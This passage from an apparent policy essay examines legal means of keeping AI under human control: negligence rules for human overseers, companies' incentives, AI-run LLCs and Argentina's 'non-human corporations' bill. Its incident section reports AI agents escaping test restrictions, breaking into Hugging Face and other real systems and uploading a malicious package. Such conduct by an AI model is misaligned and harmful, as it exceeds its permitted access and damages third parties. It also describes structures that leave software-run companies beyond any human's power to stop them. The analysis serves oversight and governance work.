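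In Green's scheme, an algorithm's suitability depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires. Software that has passed rigorous tests could take over most decisions that follow fixed rules. People should decide alone when the software is unreliable and the decision calls for judgment. In intermediate cases, people would decide alone by default, and an agency could add the software only after experiments showed that people decide better with it. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however well people supervised them.

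Under this scheme, the benefits office would have to test its caseworkers before it bought the software. It might plant a hundred errors among real files and count how many the caseworkers caught with ninety seconds per file and with fifteen minutes. If they caught only twenty, the office could not present them as a safeguard. It would also have to keep monitoring the caseworkers once the software was in use.

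Under Green's proposal, identifiable people would decide whether to use a system, and could refuse or withdraw it. That is close to the human-control condition, except that Green would let trustworthy software decide routine cases with little or no human involvement. His scheme also depends on the reviewing body, because a city council that wants to save money may approve a report it has not understood, just as a tired caseworker confirms a decision. Green takes his model from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where surveillance technology has needed the city council's approval after a public meeting since 2018. That such a procedure exists does not yet show that councillors catch more errors than officials do.

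### Giving the overseer a defined job

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price propose that anyone who puts a human in the loop should first decide what the human is there to do. They distinguish several roles, and Htin adopts two of them for use in court. In a "friction" role, the person slows the process down. A judge might have to write down her reasons before seeing a defendant's risk score, and reconsider if the two diverge. In a "resilience" role, the person takes over when the software cannot handle a case. A loan officer could do this only if the software flagged applications unlike anything in its training data.

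An inspector can test human oversight against a defined role. If the caseworker's job is to catch errors, the office can measure her catch rate. If her job is to listen to applicants, a low catch rate is not a failure on her part, but the office must find another way to catch the errors. Without a stated role, the office can call her a safeguard in its annual report while using her only to sign off on decisions.

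Chiodo and colleagues distinguish a person who can only accept or stop the machine's result, one who makes the final choice among its results, and one who works with it back and forth. They favour the third arrangement for safety because it gives the person more chances to notice problems and use their own judgment. But they also find an unavoidable trade-off between making a system explainable and making clear who is responsible for its results. If a doctor and a program reach a wrong diagnosis over twenty exchanges, it may be hard to say afterwards whose mistake it was.

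### Oversight under negligence law

Htin's own proposal, in the JOLT Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, is to judge oversight by the law of negligence, under which people must pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. American courts often decide what is reasonable with a formula that bears the name of the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if she omits a precaution for which

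B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, the fair comparison is between B and the part it would prevent.

Htin gives no worked figures, so this example uses an invented hospital. Its software misreads one scan in 100, and each mistake costs a patient $10,000 on average, so P × L is $100 per scan. A doctor who checks the software's reading costs the hospital $60 per scan, including the extra tests that her false alarms cause. She might catch every mistake, or only 44% of them, as the experts in *EduPanel* did. For another $5 per scan, the hospital could have her record her own reading before she sees the software's, which in this example would raise her catch rate from 44% to 80%.

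| Precaution | Burden (B) per scan | Harm it prevents per scan | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor who catches every mistake | $60 | $100 | Yes |
| A doctor who catches 44% | $60 | $44 | No |
| A doctor who reads the scan first and catches 80% | $65 | $80 | Yes |

The hospital would be negligent if it employed no doctor to check the scans, because it could have arranged the work so that a doctor was worth paying for. It would also be negligent if it employed one but didn't spend the extra $5 that would have prevented another $36 of harm. The formula therefore shifts the focus from the doctor's concentration on a particular afternoon to the job the hospital gave her.

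In practice, courts seldom have such numbers. Htin worries mainly about B, the burden of checking. If a hospital buys software because it detects patterns that no doctor can see, a doctor cannot verify the result, however long they spend on it. The burden becomes practically infinite, and on a literal reading of the formula the hospital is not negligent for leaving the software unchecked. Victims would then have the weakest claims against the systems that people are least able to oversee.

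Htin would therefore replace the vague duty to watch the machine with duties that a court can check. Deployers such as hospitals would have to design the overseer's job around human abilities and train overseers for the system's failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless it could prove that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system in use and report serious failures to a central database, which would gradually give courts better estimates of P.

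One weakness of this protection for developers who follow a standard is that a company can complete all the paperwork and still sell software that nobody can supervise. Negligence law also normally applies only after someone has been harmed and sued, and it values oversight only for the harm it prevents. If the hospital could not raise the doctor's catch rate above 44%, it could lawfully remove her and let the software run alone. The human-control condition would forbid that unless other people could still correct and stop the software. The two rules' requirements become more similar as mistakes become more harmful. If each mistake cost $20,000, a doctor who caught 44% would prevent $88 of harm for $60, and the hospital would be negligent without her.

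## Whether companies can be trusted to set their own level of control

Negligence law lets the hospital's managers decide first whether a doctor is worth $60 a scan. This is tolerable if the managers want the right answer. There is reason to doubt that they do, because according to step 4 of the argument for human control, companies have interests in weakening control over their systems.

Step 4 is hard to deny if taken literally, because control costs money and companies would rather spend less. But factory owners would also save money by leaving the guards off their machines, and many fit them anyway. Justifying a legal condition requires the stronger claim that companies' reasons for loosening control often outweigh their reasons for keeping it.

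### What a company gains from weaker control

The most obvious gain for a company that reduces human control is lower wage costs. If a bank cut its loan reviewers from fifty to ten, that alone would be weak evidence that it had put savings ahead of adequate control, since its software might have improved. The evidence would be stronger if the software still made as many mistakes as before, or if a memo showed that managers had weighed the savings against the wrongful refusals they expected. Outsiders rarely see such memos unless they are disclosed in a lawsuit.

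Review also takes time. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) describes how hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19, predicting its spread and caring for patients appeared within months in 2020. Developers built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. Studies later found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for real patients, although hospitals were already using them. The episode shows that, in a rush, tools can reach patients without adequate review. It is weaker evidence about commercial motives, because hospitals also wanted speed during the pandemic. To isolate those motives, a researcher would have to compare how long the same developers test a product with and without a sales deadline.

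Competition makes delay more expensive. Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, accepts that no company wants its models to cause harm, but argues that a race to market punishes the careful ones. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was campaigning for a bill at the time. The logic can be checked with invented figures. Two developers are each ready to release a model, and each can first spend two months on a safety review. One developer's profit depends on what its rival does:

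| | The rival does the review | The rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does the review | $500 million | $200 million |
| The developer skips it | $700 million | $400 million |

The developer earns $200 million more by skipping the review, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both skip it and earn $400 million each, although each would earn $500 million if both did the review. A law requiring the review would therefore leave both companies richer.

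If skipping the review raises the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, and a disaster would cost the developer $5 billion in damages and lost customers, the expected loss is $100 million and skipping is still profitable. At five percentage points, the expected loss rises to $250 million and skipping is no longer profitable. However, the developer counts only its own losses. If the disaster would also cost other people $50 billion, then at two percentage points the developer would impose an expected loss of $1 billion on them for a net gain of $100 million.

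A working paper by three economists, summarised by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), suggests that incentives, market structure and public policy may determine whether developers put speed or safety first. If developers tended to shorten tests or drop safeguards soon after a rival's release, but not at other times, that would be evidence that competition weakens control.

Companies also know more about their systems than regulators do. This lets them save money or time without anyone outside noticing, though it does not in itself make them want weaker control. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes a major gap between companies' and governments' understanding of the technology, and argues for mandatory incident reports because companies may be reluctant to disclose serious failures. One can test whether a company exploits this gap by comparing what it knew on a given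 day with what it had told the authorities by then.

### Who should decide instead

Legal scholars who distrust companies to set their own level of control disagree about who should decide instead. Paul Nemitz, who worked in the European Commission's justice department, wanted legislatures to decide. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018), he asked which of AI's challenges society can safely leave to ethics and which require enforceable rules with the legitimacy of a democratic process. He called for developers to build democracy, the rule of law and human rights into the design of AI, and for a three-level assessment of new technologies' impact.

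In a shorter essay for FEPS (2019), a European political foundation, Nemitz explained why he would not rely on companies' ethics. He traced the power of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon to four sources. They have the money to influence politics and buy start-ups, run the services on which candidates must campaign, hold detailed profiles of individuals, and dominate the costly work of turning AI research into products. Each source helps to protect the others. For instance, a company that funds research and journalism can influence how people discuss the rules for its own products.

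Some of Nemitz's evidence bears directly on step 4. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million for not telling the truth during the review of its WhatsApp takeover. This is a clear case of a company using its superior knowledge against a regulator. His other main example, Apple's €13 billion in unpaid Irish taxes, shows a company resisting an expensive law but has little to do with control over software. Nemitz also wrote that these companies had kept their output largely unregulated, which is less true now that the EU has its AI Act.

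His argument also creates a difficulty for his own remedy. If these companies have such good access to legislators, they can use it to weaken the law meant to restrain them. Sharma writes that government lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone and, at worst, gives in to the industry's persuasion. She adds that people who sue technology companies have had little success.

Sharma would therefore turn AI engineering into a licensed profession like medicine. Only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. They would agree on technical and ethical standards for each field, and engineers who fell below them could face malpractice claims and lose their livelihoods. She wants to shift control over information and system design from companies to engineers.

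Under such a scheme, an engineer at the company that makes the delivery robots could refuse to approve a model with no working stop command, and her employer could not have someone without a licence approve it instead. But the company would still pay her salary and decide whether to promote her. Hundreds of people may also work on one large model, so it could be hard to say whose approval counts. Sharma would have the profession police itself, which would give engineers much of the discretion that companies lost, so the human-control condition would still need a legal minimum that the profession could not lower.

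David Rubenstein, an American law professor, argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (Just Security, November 2026) that US states may act on AI safety, and may even have a moral duty to, unless Congress does. In March, in *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, he had criticised a White House plan that asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome, calling the four-page plan "thin on details". According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI*, he regards the decentralised American system as "more resilient to regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to dominate the officials who regulate it. This partly answers the problem in Nemitz's argument, because a company that won over California's legislature would still have to deal with Illinois, whereas winning over Congress could let it escape strict rules everywhere.

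Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress to regulate AI instead of the states because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations. Some states have already passed their own laws. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) describes a California law, SB 53, that requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and an Illinois law that builds on it. According to the commentary, these laws will probably become a national standard in practice. They narrow the gap between what companies know about their systems and what others know, but even full disclosure doesn't ensure that anyone can stop a system.

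### When tests reached real systems

The incidents of 2026 are the best record so far of how developers control their own models. The best known is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a security test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July. Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap* that the company contained the attack, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside investigators and informed law enforcement. It announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack but did not know whose models were involved. On 21 July, OpenAI said they were its own.

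According to the Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), the models found a previously unknown vulnerability and escaped their internet access restrictions. Hugging Face held data related to the test.

The break-in shows that OpenAI, a rich developer with good reasons to contain its models, failed to do so. It is poor evidence that the company wanted weak control, because OpenAI had nothing to gain from it. The failure is a problem of competence, which step 4 does not cover. A company may sincerely intend to keep enough control but misjudge how much it has. Outside inspectors could help if they understood the systems well enough to find what the company had missed.

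The five days are more relevant to how much more companies know than everyone else. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy institute IAPS, points out that officials and the public depended on voluntary disclosure for what they learned. IAPS wanted Congress to ask whether OpenAI had noticed the breach before Hugging Face did, how long the models had been outside their test environment, and whether the company had rules for reporting breaches of this kind. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 20 July and spoke the next day, it behaved very differently than if it had known since the 16th.

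Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), in *Lawfare Daily*, report that OpenAI later published a review of the incident, and that the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research produced one too. But OpenAI has been less open about some other incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* states that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about what the Act requires may partly explain this. If so, the remedy is a clearer duty, and OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence of its motives.

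Other developers had similar failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests.

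In Anthropic's cases, the people running the tests lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. They may have been able to halt a model, but they did not know it had reached a real company. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an unflattering judgment of its own product. But it chose which evidence to examine and how to describe the result, so its finding that the models hid nothing is less reliable than the same finding from an independent investigator.

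Companies that report incidents are not necessarily the most careless. Leicht notes in *Locked Down* that the worst risks seem to emerge from the most safety-conscious places because, for now, only they have access to models above a certain level of danger. A developer that tests little will also find little to report. Regulators therefore cannot judge which companies to trust by counting incidents, unless all companies have to look equally hard for problems.

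*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) argues that the real danger in the attack on Hugging Face is self-serving hype, which leads regulators to the wrong fixes. OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". A company that presents a failure as proof of its model's extraordinary power may distract officials from duller questions, such as who checked the test network. The company would again benefit from knowing more than the regulator, since officials have to rely on it for a first account of what happened. In November, scholars at a Harvard Law School forum discussed what the attack reveals about how government should respond (Harvard Law Today, 2026).

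### Commitments that companies can withdraw

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. A developer that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do accepts the lowest figure in the table above, $200 million, if they continue.

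Commercial pressure would explain the decision, but so would a sincere belief that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. We cannot tell from the decision itself which motive prevailed. With either motive, the commitment was binding only for as long as the company wanted it to be.

A month later, Owono criticized such promises more generally in an article for Just Security. She compares the rules that technology companies write for themselves with the commercial law that medieval merchants developed, and argues that such rules work only if outsiders can hold the companies to them. Her examples of inadequate internal accountability are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's own safety rules, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's decisions are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it overrules managers.

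Microsoft's written promise looks stronger. THE Journal reported in September that the company had drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This counts against the view that companies always prefer weaker control, because a model that gives up on a task is less useful to customers. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then, the code is evidence only of what Microsoft is willing to say. Tests in which a model could finish its work only by resisting shutdown would be better evidence, especially if Microsoft kept the rule after losing customers over it.

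The White House has obtained promises from several companies. On 29 September, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

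A joint promise removes part of the competitive problem, because a company that pays for auditors knows that five others have agreed to do the same. Outside auditors could also narrow the gap in knowledge. But the commitments are voluntary, so breaking them is not in itself illegal. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and without a standard an auditor can describe a company's controls but has trouble saying that they are inadequate. Much will depend on whether auditors may publish what they find and whether a company can replace one it dislikes. The first deadline has not passed, so nobody can yet judge how well the companies have kept their word.

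### The companies' case

In discussing whether to leave AI safety to the market, *Radical Optionality* grants that companies have strong incentives to avoid catastrophes that would damage their reputations and provoke strict regulation. In the invented example above, the $5 billion represents this incentive, which made the review worthwhile once the risk was high enough. The incentive is strongest for failures that the public will hear about and can trace to one company. It does much less to protect the applicant whom lending software wrongly refuses, since she may never learn of the mistake.

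A careless developer that causes a disaster can also damage the reputation of careful ones, which lose customers if the public comes to distrust the whole industry. CNAS's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) warns that one firm's laxity can threaten the others' incentives, and advises against relying on self-regulation, although companies have begun to test for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards.

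Liability for harm gives companies another reason to be careful. A commentary from LawAI argues that liability would work better for AI than a tax on risk, because people can often trace a harm to a particular system and its developer, while it is hard to calculate how much a single decision in a laboratory adds to the overall danger. However, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article, finds that current American law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence, which is hard when the defendant has most of the evidence.

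Victims may also decide not to sue. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but that his own company would not take legal action for now. Companies may also ask for relief from liability, and if they get it, they can no longer cite liability as a reason to trust them. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain predicts that developers will say they cannot afford to run their models if they are responsible for everything the models produce.

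The companies' best argument is their technical knowledge. Their engineers know where a stop command might fail, and a legislator who wrote its design into law would probably get it wrong or find it outdated within months. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) adds that Congress "simply isn't up to the job". The March post defends an informal system in which companies and national security officials settle safety standards between themselves. By its account, this system had avoided major catastrophes, kept the burden on companies manageable and stayed flexible, at least until Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

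The break-in at Hugging Face came four months later, so the claim about catastrophes needs reexamining, though few people would call that incident a catastrophe. The informal system is also a poor example of companies controlling themselves. Klonick writes that the US government had already requested or forced delays to the release of some models. If so, developers were under pressure from officials, and the record doesn't show how they would behave without it. The public also cannot see or enforce the terms of such a deal.

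Companies' superior knowledge is a better reason to let them choose the method of control than the amount. A statute could require that named employees be able to halt every running copy of a system within one minute, and that an outside inspector test this four times a year without warning. The company would decide which software and staff it needed, but it could not decide that ten minutes was good enough because a faster switch cost more.

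The companies can also point to their disclosures. Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and Anthropic investigated its own incidents and published the results. These are signs of good faith, even if OpenAI may have expected the police or Hugging Face's investigators to trace the attack. They show that companies sometimes reveal failures against their short-term interest. But a regulator would also need to know how often companies keep quiet, and it cannot learn that from voluntary disclosures.

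### Asking a court to halt development

On 12 November 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which would take the decision about control away from the companies. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

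Executives' warnings about AI are useful evidence because their companies can hardly dismiss them as uninformed. But executives who say that AI could be catastrophic have not admitted that their own companies are now breaking the law. They may mean that a careless rival or a hostile government would cause the catastrophe. If plaintiffs can use such warnings against the executives who give them, executives may also stop warning the public, which would then know even less about the risks.

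Unlike a voluntary accord, a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, including memos that would show whether managers traded control for money or speed. It can also punish a company that disobeys. But the nonprofits want development to stop, whereas the human-control condition would let a company build and run any system that people can direct, correct and halt. A judge could refuse to stop development without deciding how much control is enough. If the nonprofits win, the order will bind the companies they sued, but a developer elsewhere could carry on as before.

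## Governments that compete to host companies run by AI

If a Californian court halted the five companies' work, another government might try to attract it. Step 4 of the argument for human control covers governments as well as companies, and changing company law is one way a government can loosen that control. Legislators decide which kinds of company may exist, whether a human has to direct them, and what they must disclose. A country that registers companies run by AI can collect fees and taxes from them, while much of the harm they do may fall on people in other countries.

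### How to form a company that no human controls

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already makes such companies possible. He starts from the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of company whose owners are called members. The members can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

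1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program, and any equipment it runs on, to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, leaving an LLC with no members.

The LLC can still own property, make contracts and go to court, but the program now decides what the LLC does. The program never becomes a legal person, so a state law that denies personhood to AI might not affect the arrangement. The program also doesn't need to be intelligent. Bayern thinks a simple online broker would work, as long as the founder has hired a lawyer in advance to answer lawsuits, since a defendant who never responds can lose by default.

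Bayern says only steps 2 and 4 are open to dispute. His colleague Lauren Scholz has argued that a contract which defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite for a court to enforce, though she did not apply this argument to his method. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make hers as precise as necessary. Matthew Scherer, his main critic, disputes step 4 because he expects courts to refuse to let an LLC continue once its only member has left, regardless of the statute's literal wording.

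Bayern has two ways around Scherer's objection. The founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and withdraw from both, so that each has a member but neither has a human one. Statutes on ordinary corporations restrict the votes attached to shares held this way, but LLC statutes generally do not. Alternatively, the founder can keep thousands of human members and require them to agree unanimously to any change. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs, Bayern asks whether that company really differs from one with no members.

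The company has many human owners, but it doesn't meet the human-control condition because none of them can direct or stop it. A law that only required human members would therefore not ensure human control.

Bayern accepts that the LLC remains subject to outside regulation, that a state could sue to dissolve it, and that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on. But dissolving the LLC does not switch off its program, which may be running on rented servers in another country.

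### What the registering government gains

In *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor LoPucki (2018) thinks Bayern's method is sound and finds it alarming. American states compete to sell company registrations, and founders can choose a state without doing any business there. Many scholars approve of this competition because it makes legislators responsive to investors. LoPucki thinks that companies would rather not be regulated at all, and that states therefore end up racing towards "no meaningful regulation".

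If one state required every company to have a human in control, founders who disliked the rule would register elsewhere, and existing companies could move. The state would lose their fees without making anyone safer. It would also struggle to enforce the rule, because American states often do not know who controls the companies they register. A 2021 federal law was meant to make most companies name the people behind them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States. LoPucki concludes that competition between governments, and the ease with which companies can move, make it virtually impossible for any government to regulate software's control of companies.

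A hypothetical example shows why a small country might be tempted to host companies run by AI. Suppose it registers 100,000 of them, and each pays $500 in fees and causes $2,000 of uncompensated harm a year. The country earns $50 million, and the harm totals $200 million. Only 2% of the companies' business is with the country's residents, so they suffer $4 million of the harm. The country gains $46 million overall, while people elsewhere bear the remaining $196 million of harm.

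However, competition has not removed every rule requiring humans. Delaware, which dominates the American market for incorporation, requires every director of a corporation to be human, and British law requires each company to have at least one human director. These rules probably survive because they barely burden ordinary companies, nearly all of which have someone to appoint. Delaware also has no such rule for LLCs, so a founder who wants no humans can form an LLC instead. The rules will face a harder test if companies can save a lot of money by doing without people and start asking legislators to let them.

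### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's government has openly tried to attract such companies. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the companies law in force since 1972. President Milei then presented the plan to foreign readers in the *Financial Times*, writing, "We are open for business." He promised unregulated AI, a low corporate tax rate, and a new category of company in which human shareholders "may participate, but are not required", according to the news site Futurism.

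The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) explains that the bill itself relies more on humans. Its most autonomous company form is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules run as code on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Even this form would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for obligations taken on while forming the company, but only until the company is properly registered. Someone the company injured a year after that could not rely on the promoter's liability.

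Daniel Vítolo, who used to run Argentina's company registry, says in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the media overstate what the bill contains. He points out that AI is still not a legal person in Argentina, although he would like to make it one to regulate it.

The bill has struggled in the Senate. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told a committee on 24 June that there was no reason to expect these companies to be less safe, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports that the doubts raised about the bill concerned liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs.

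In August the government gave way. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that every automated company would need someone responsible for it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concludes that this rules out a company with no human participation. That may be too optimistic, because the responsible party could be a human or a legal person, such as another company. Bullrich spoke of a board with at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. Unless the final text requires humans behind that legal person too, a second company run by AI might fill the post, much as Bayern's two LLCs serve as each other's members.

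At the end of August, the government was still negotiating changes to the bill to win votes, according to Beraza (2026) in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*. A month later the bill had still not become law, and experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void. Another bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies but has "human responsibility" in its title.

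Milei's article is good evidence for step 4, since a head of government offered looser rules to attract business. But to get the votes it needed, the government had to offer more human responsibility than it had planned.

### Registration as a handle or as a shield

Milei also has an argument that does not depend on investment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected in the *Financial Times* that nobody can send an AI to prison. Milei answered that nobody can imprison a company either, and that the law deters them with fines, confiscation and dissolution. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he thinks AI-run businesses may emerge with or without a law, and that legal status would let the authorities monitor them, seize their assets or close them down.

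Milei says the deterrence depends on whether the AI "values its own survival, continuity, or resources". But these companies would have limited liability, so they would have little to lose, like an A-corp with little money. Milei also suggests that an AI that can precisely calculate the consequences of its actions might be more cautious than a human manager. With so little at stake for the company, that calculation could just as well favour taking large risks with other people's safety.

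Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, an AI researcher, made a more careful case in *Science* in 2023. They expected AI systems that no human directs to enter the legal system through forms such as the LLC, and thought existing law was better prepared for this than many people believed. They preferred putting powerful AI inside a legal entity to trying to ban it, because victims and regulators would then have a definite target for legal action. They also proposed building legal rules into AI agents and training other AI systems to check that the agents comply.

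The last two proposals don't require a company without humans, because a company with a human board can train its software to follow the law and use a second program to check it. LoPucki and Milei take opposite views on the remaining point, the definite target. LoPucki thinks legal status gives software an identity under which it can trade, grow rich and hide the fact that no human is in charge. Such companies would do best in crime, because a program can't be physically caught and doesn't fear prison.

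Which of them is right depends largely on what the public register contains. An investigator can start from an entry that shows that software runs the company, who founded it and where its money is. If the entry lists only a name and a postal address, the company gains access to banks and courts while the investigator learns almost nothing. Governments competing for registrations have a reason to require less information.

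Brakel, replying to Milei for the Future of Life Institute, argues that firms would use AI-run companies to avoid liability for risky work. Scholars made the same objection to electronic persons. He adds that the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had cited as a model, could act only as fast as its human officers, while an AI system can make thousands of copies of itself. This makes it harder to control companies through registration, because a regulator who dissolves one company may find the same software running fifty others.

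Brakel also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters wanted AI always treated as a tool under human control. The poll does not measure Argentine opinion, but it suggests that an elected government could also lose support by loosening control.

### Recognition across borders

A lenient law in one country matters more if other countries have to accept the companies created under it. American states generally leave a company's internal organisation to the law of the state where it registered, under the internal affairs doctrine. Bayern therefore thinks his method needs to succeed in only one state.

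Thomas Burri, a Swiss law professor, has similarly argued that if one European Union member state recognised an AI system as a legal person, the freedoms of the EU's internal market could oblige the others to admit it. He, Bayern and others also wrote a paper, summarised on Oxford Law Blogs, on how existing company law could give legal personality to autonomous systems.

Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice show how this might happen. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple formed a company in England, where they needed almost no capital, to do business in Denmark, where the law required much more. The Danish authorities refused to register a branch of the company, and the Court held that they had to register it. In *Überseering* (2002), German courts refused to let a Dutch company sue over defective building work because it had moved its headquarters to Germany without reincorporating there.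 The Court held that Germany had to recognize the company's capacity to sue.

German founders began registering their companies in England to avoid Germany's minimum capital of €25,000, and in 2008 Germany introduced a form of company that needs only one euro of capital. Competition between governments can therefore lower a standard, although some German legislators may have thought the old minimum was too high anyway.

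A member state could still try to refuse a company run by AI. EU law lets a state restrict the freedom to set up business if the restriction applies equally to everyone, serves an important public interest and goes no further than necessary. The company's lawyers would argue that compulsory insurance protects victims just as well. The state would then need evidence that human control prevents harm that insurance only compensates, and the evidence from experiments on human overseers is mixed. The EU could avoid the problem by requiring human control of companies in every member state. Only companies formed within the EU have these freedoms, so a company registered in Argentina would first have to set up a subsidiary in a lenient member state.

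### A scooter company with no one in charge

Suppose Vela, a company run by AI with no human owner or director, registers in a permissive country outside the EU. It rents out 2,000 electric scooters in a strict country, where a fault in its software makes the brakes fail and a rider breaks her leg.

She can sue Vela where the accident happened. If Vela ignores the case, she will probably win by default and can ask the court to seize scooters. At $300 each they are worth $600,000, more than enough to cover a broken leg. If Vela only leases the scooters and keeps its money in the permissive country, she needs a court there to enforce the judgment, and that court may refuse. She could also sue the manufacturer, or the founder if he was careless in setting Vela up and she can find out who he was.

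The city can withdraw Vela's permit and collect the scooters from the streets, though it would have nothing to collect if Vela sold investment advice online. A court can order local payment firms to stop serving Vela. Neither the city nor the court can correct the software, and only the permissive country can dissolve Vela. Software in charge of one company could also form others, as LoPucki notes, so a new company might apply for a permit the following week.

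The strict country could also refuse to recognise Vela at all. Vela could then no longer sue a customer who didn't pay, but the injured rider might have no legal entity to sue. Some legal systems deal with this by treating an unrecognised foreign company as a partnership, which makes its members personally liable, but Vela has no members. It would be better to let people sue Vela without letting Vela sue them. American states already do something similar with out-of-state companies that trade without authorisation, which cannot bring a case until they obtain it but can still be sued.

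### Conditions for entering a market

Governments can also regulate what Vela does on their territory without regulating its internal organisation. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to providers outside the EU that sell their systems there, and requires those with high-risk systems to appoint a representative inside the EU. A strict country could refuse a permit to any scooter company, wherever registered, unless it had insurance and named people in the country who could halt all its scooters. It could also deal only with a local company run by humans.

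Testing for a working stop command avoids much of the problem of finding out who controls a foreign company. Vela could easily pay someone to appear on the register as its director, but the stop command would be harder to fake because an inspector could order the scooters to halt and see whether they did.

Such conditions would also give the permissive country's government a financial reason to require control. If the other countries kept companies run by AI out of their markets, perhaps 10,000 of the 100,000 would remain, trading at home. They would bring in $5 million in fees but cause $20 million of harm, all of it to the country's own residents.

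Competition therefore lowers standards mainly where countries accept a company simply because it is registered in another. A country with a large market can set conditions and expect companies to meet them. In a small country, Vela may decide that its riders aren't worth the expense of meeting the conditions, and the government may come under pressure to relax them.

Conditions of entry also affect only companies that want to trade openly. The criminal companies LoPucki worries about would not apply for a permit. To identify or dissolve them, a strict country needs help from the government that registered them, and that government collects a fee from every company it registers.

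## Governments' control of their own AI, and who could bind them

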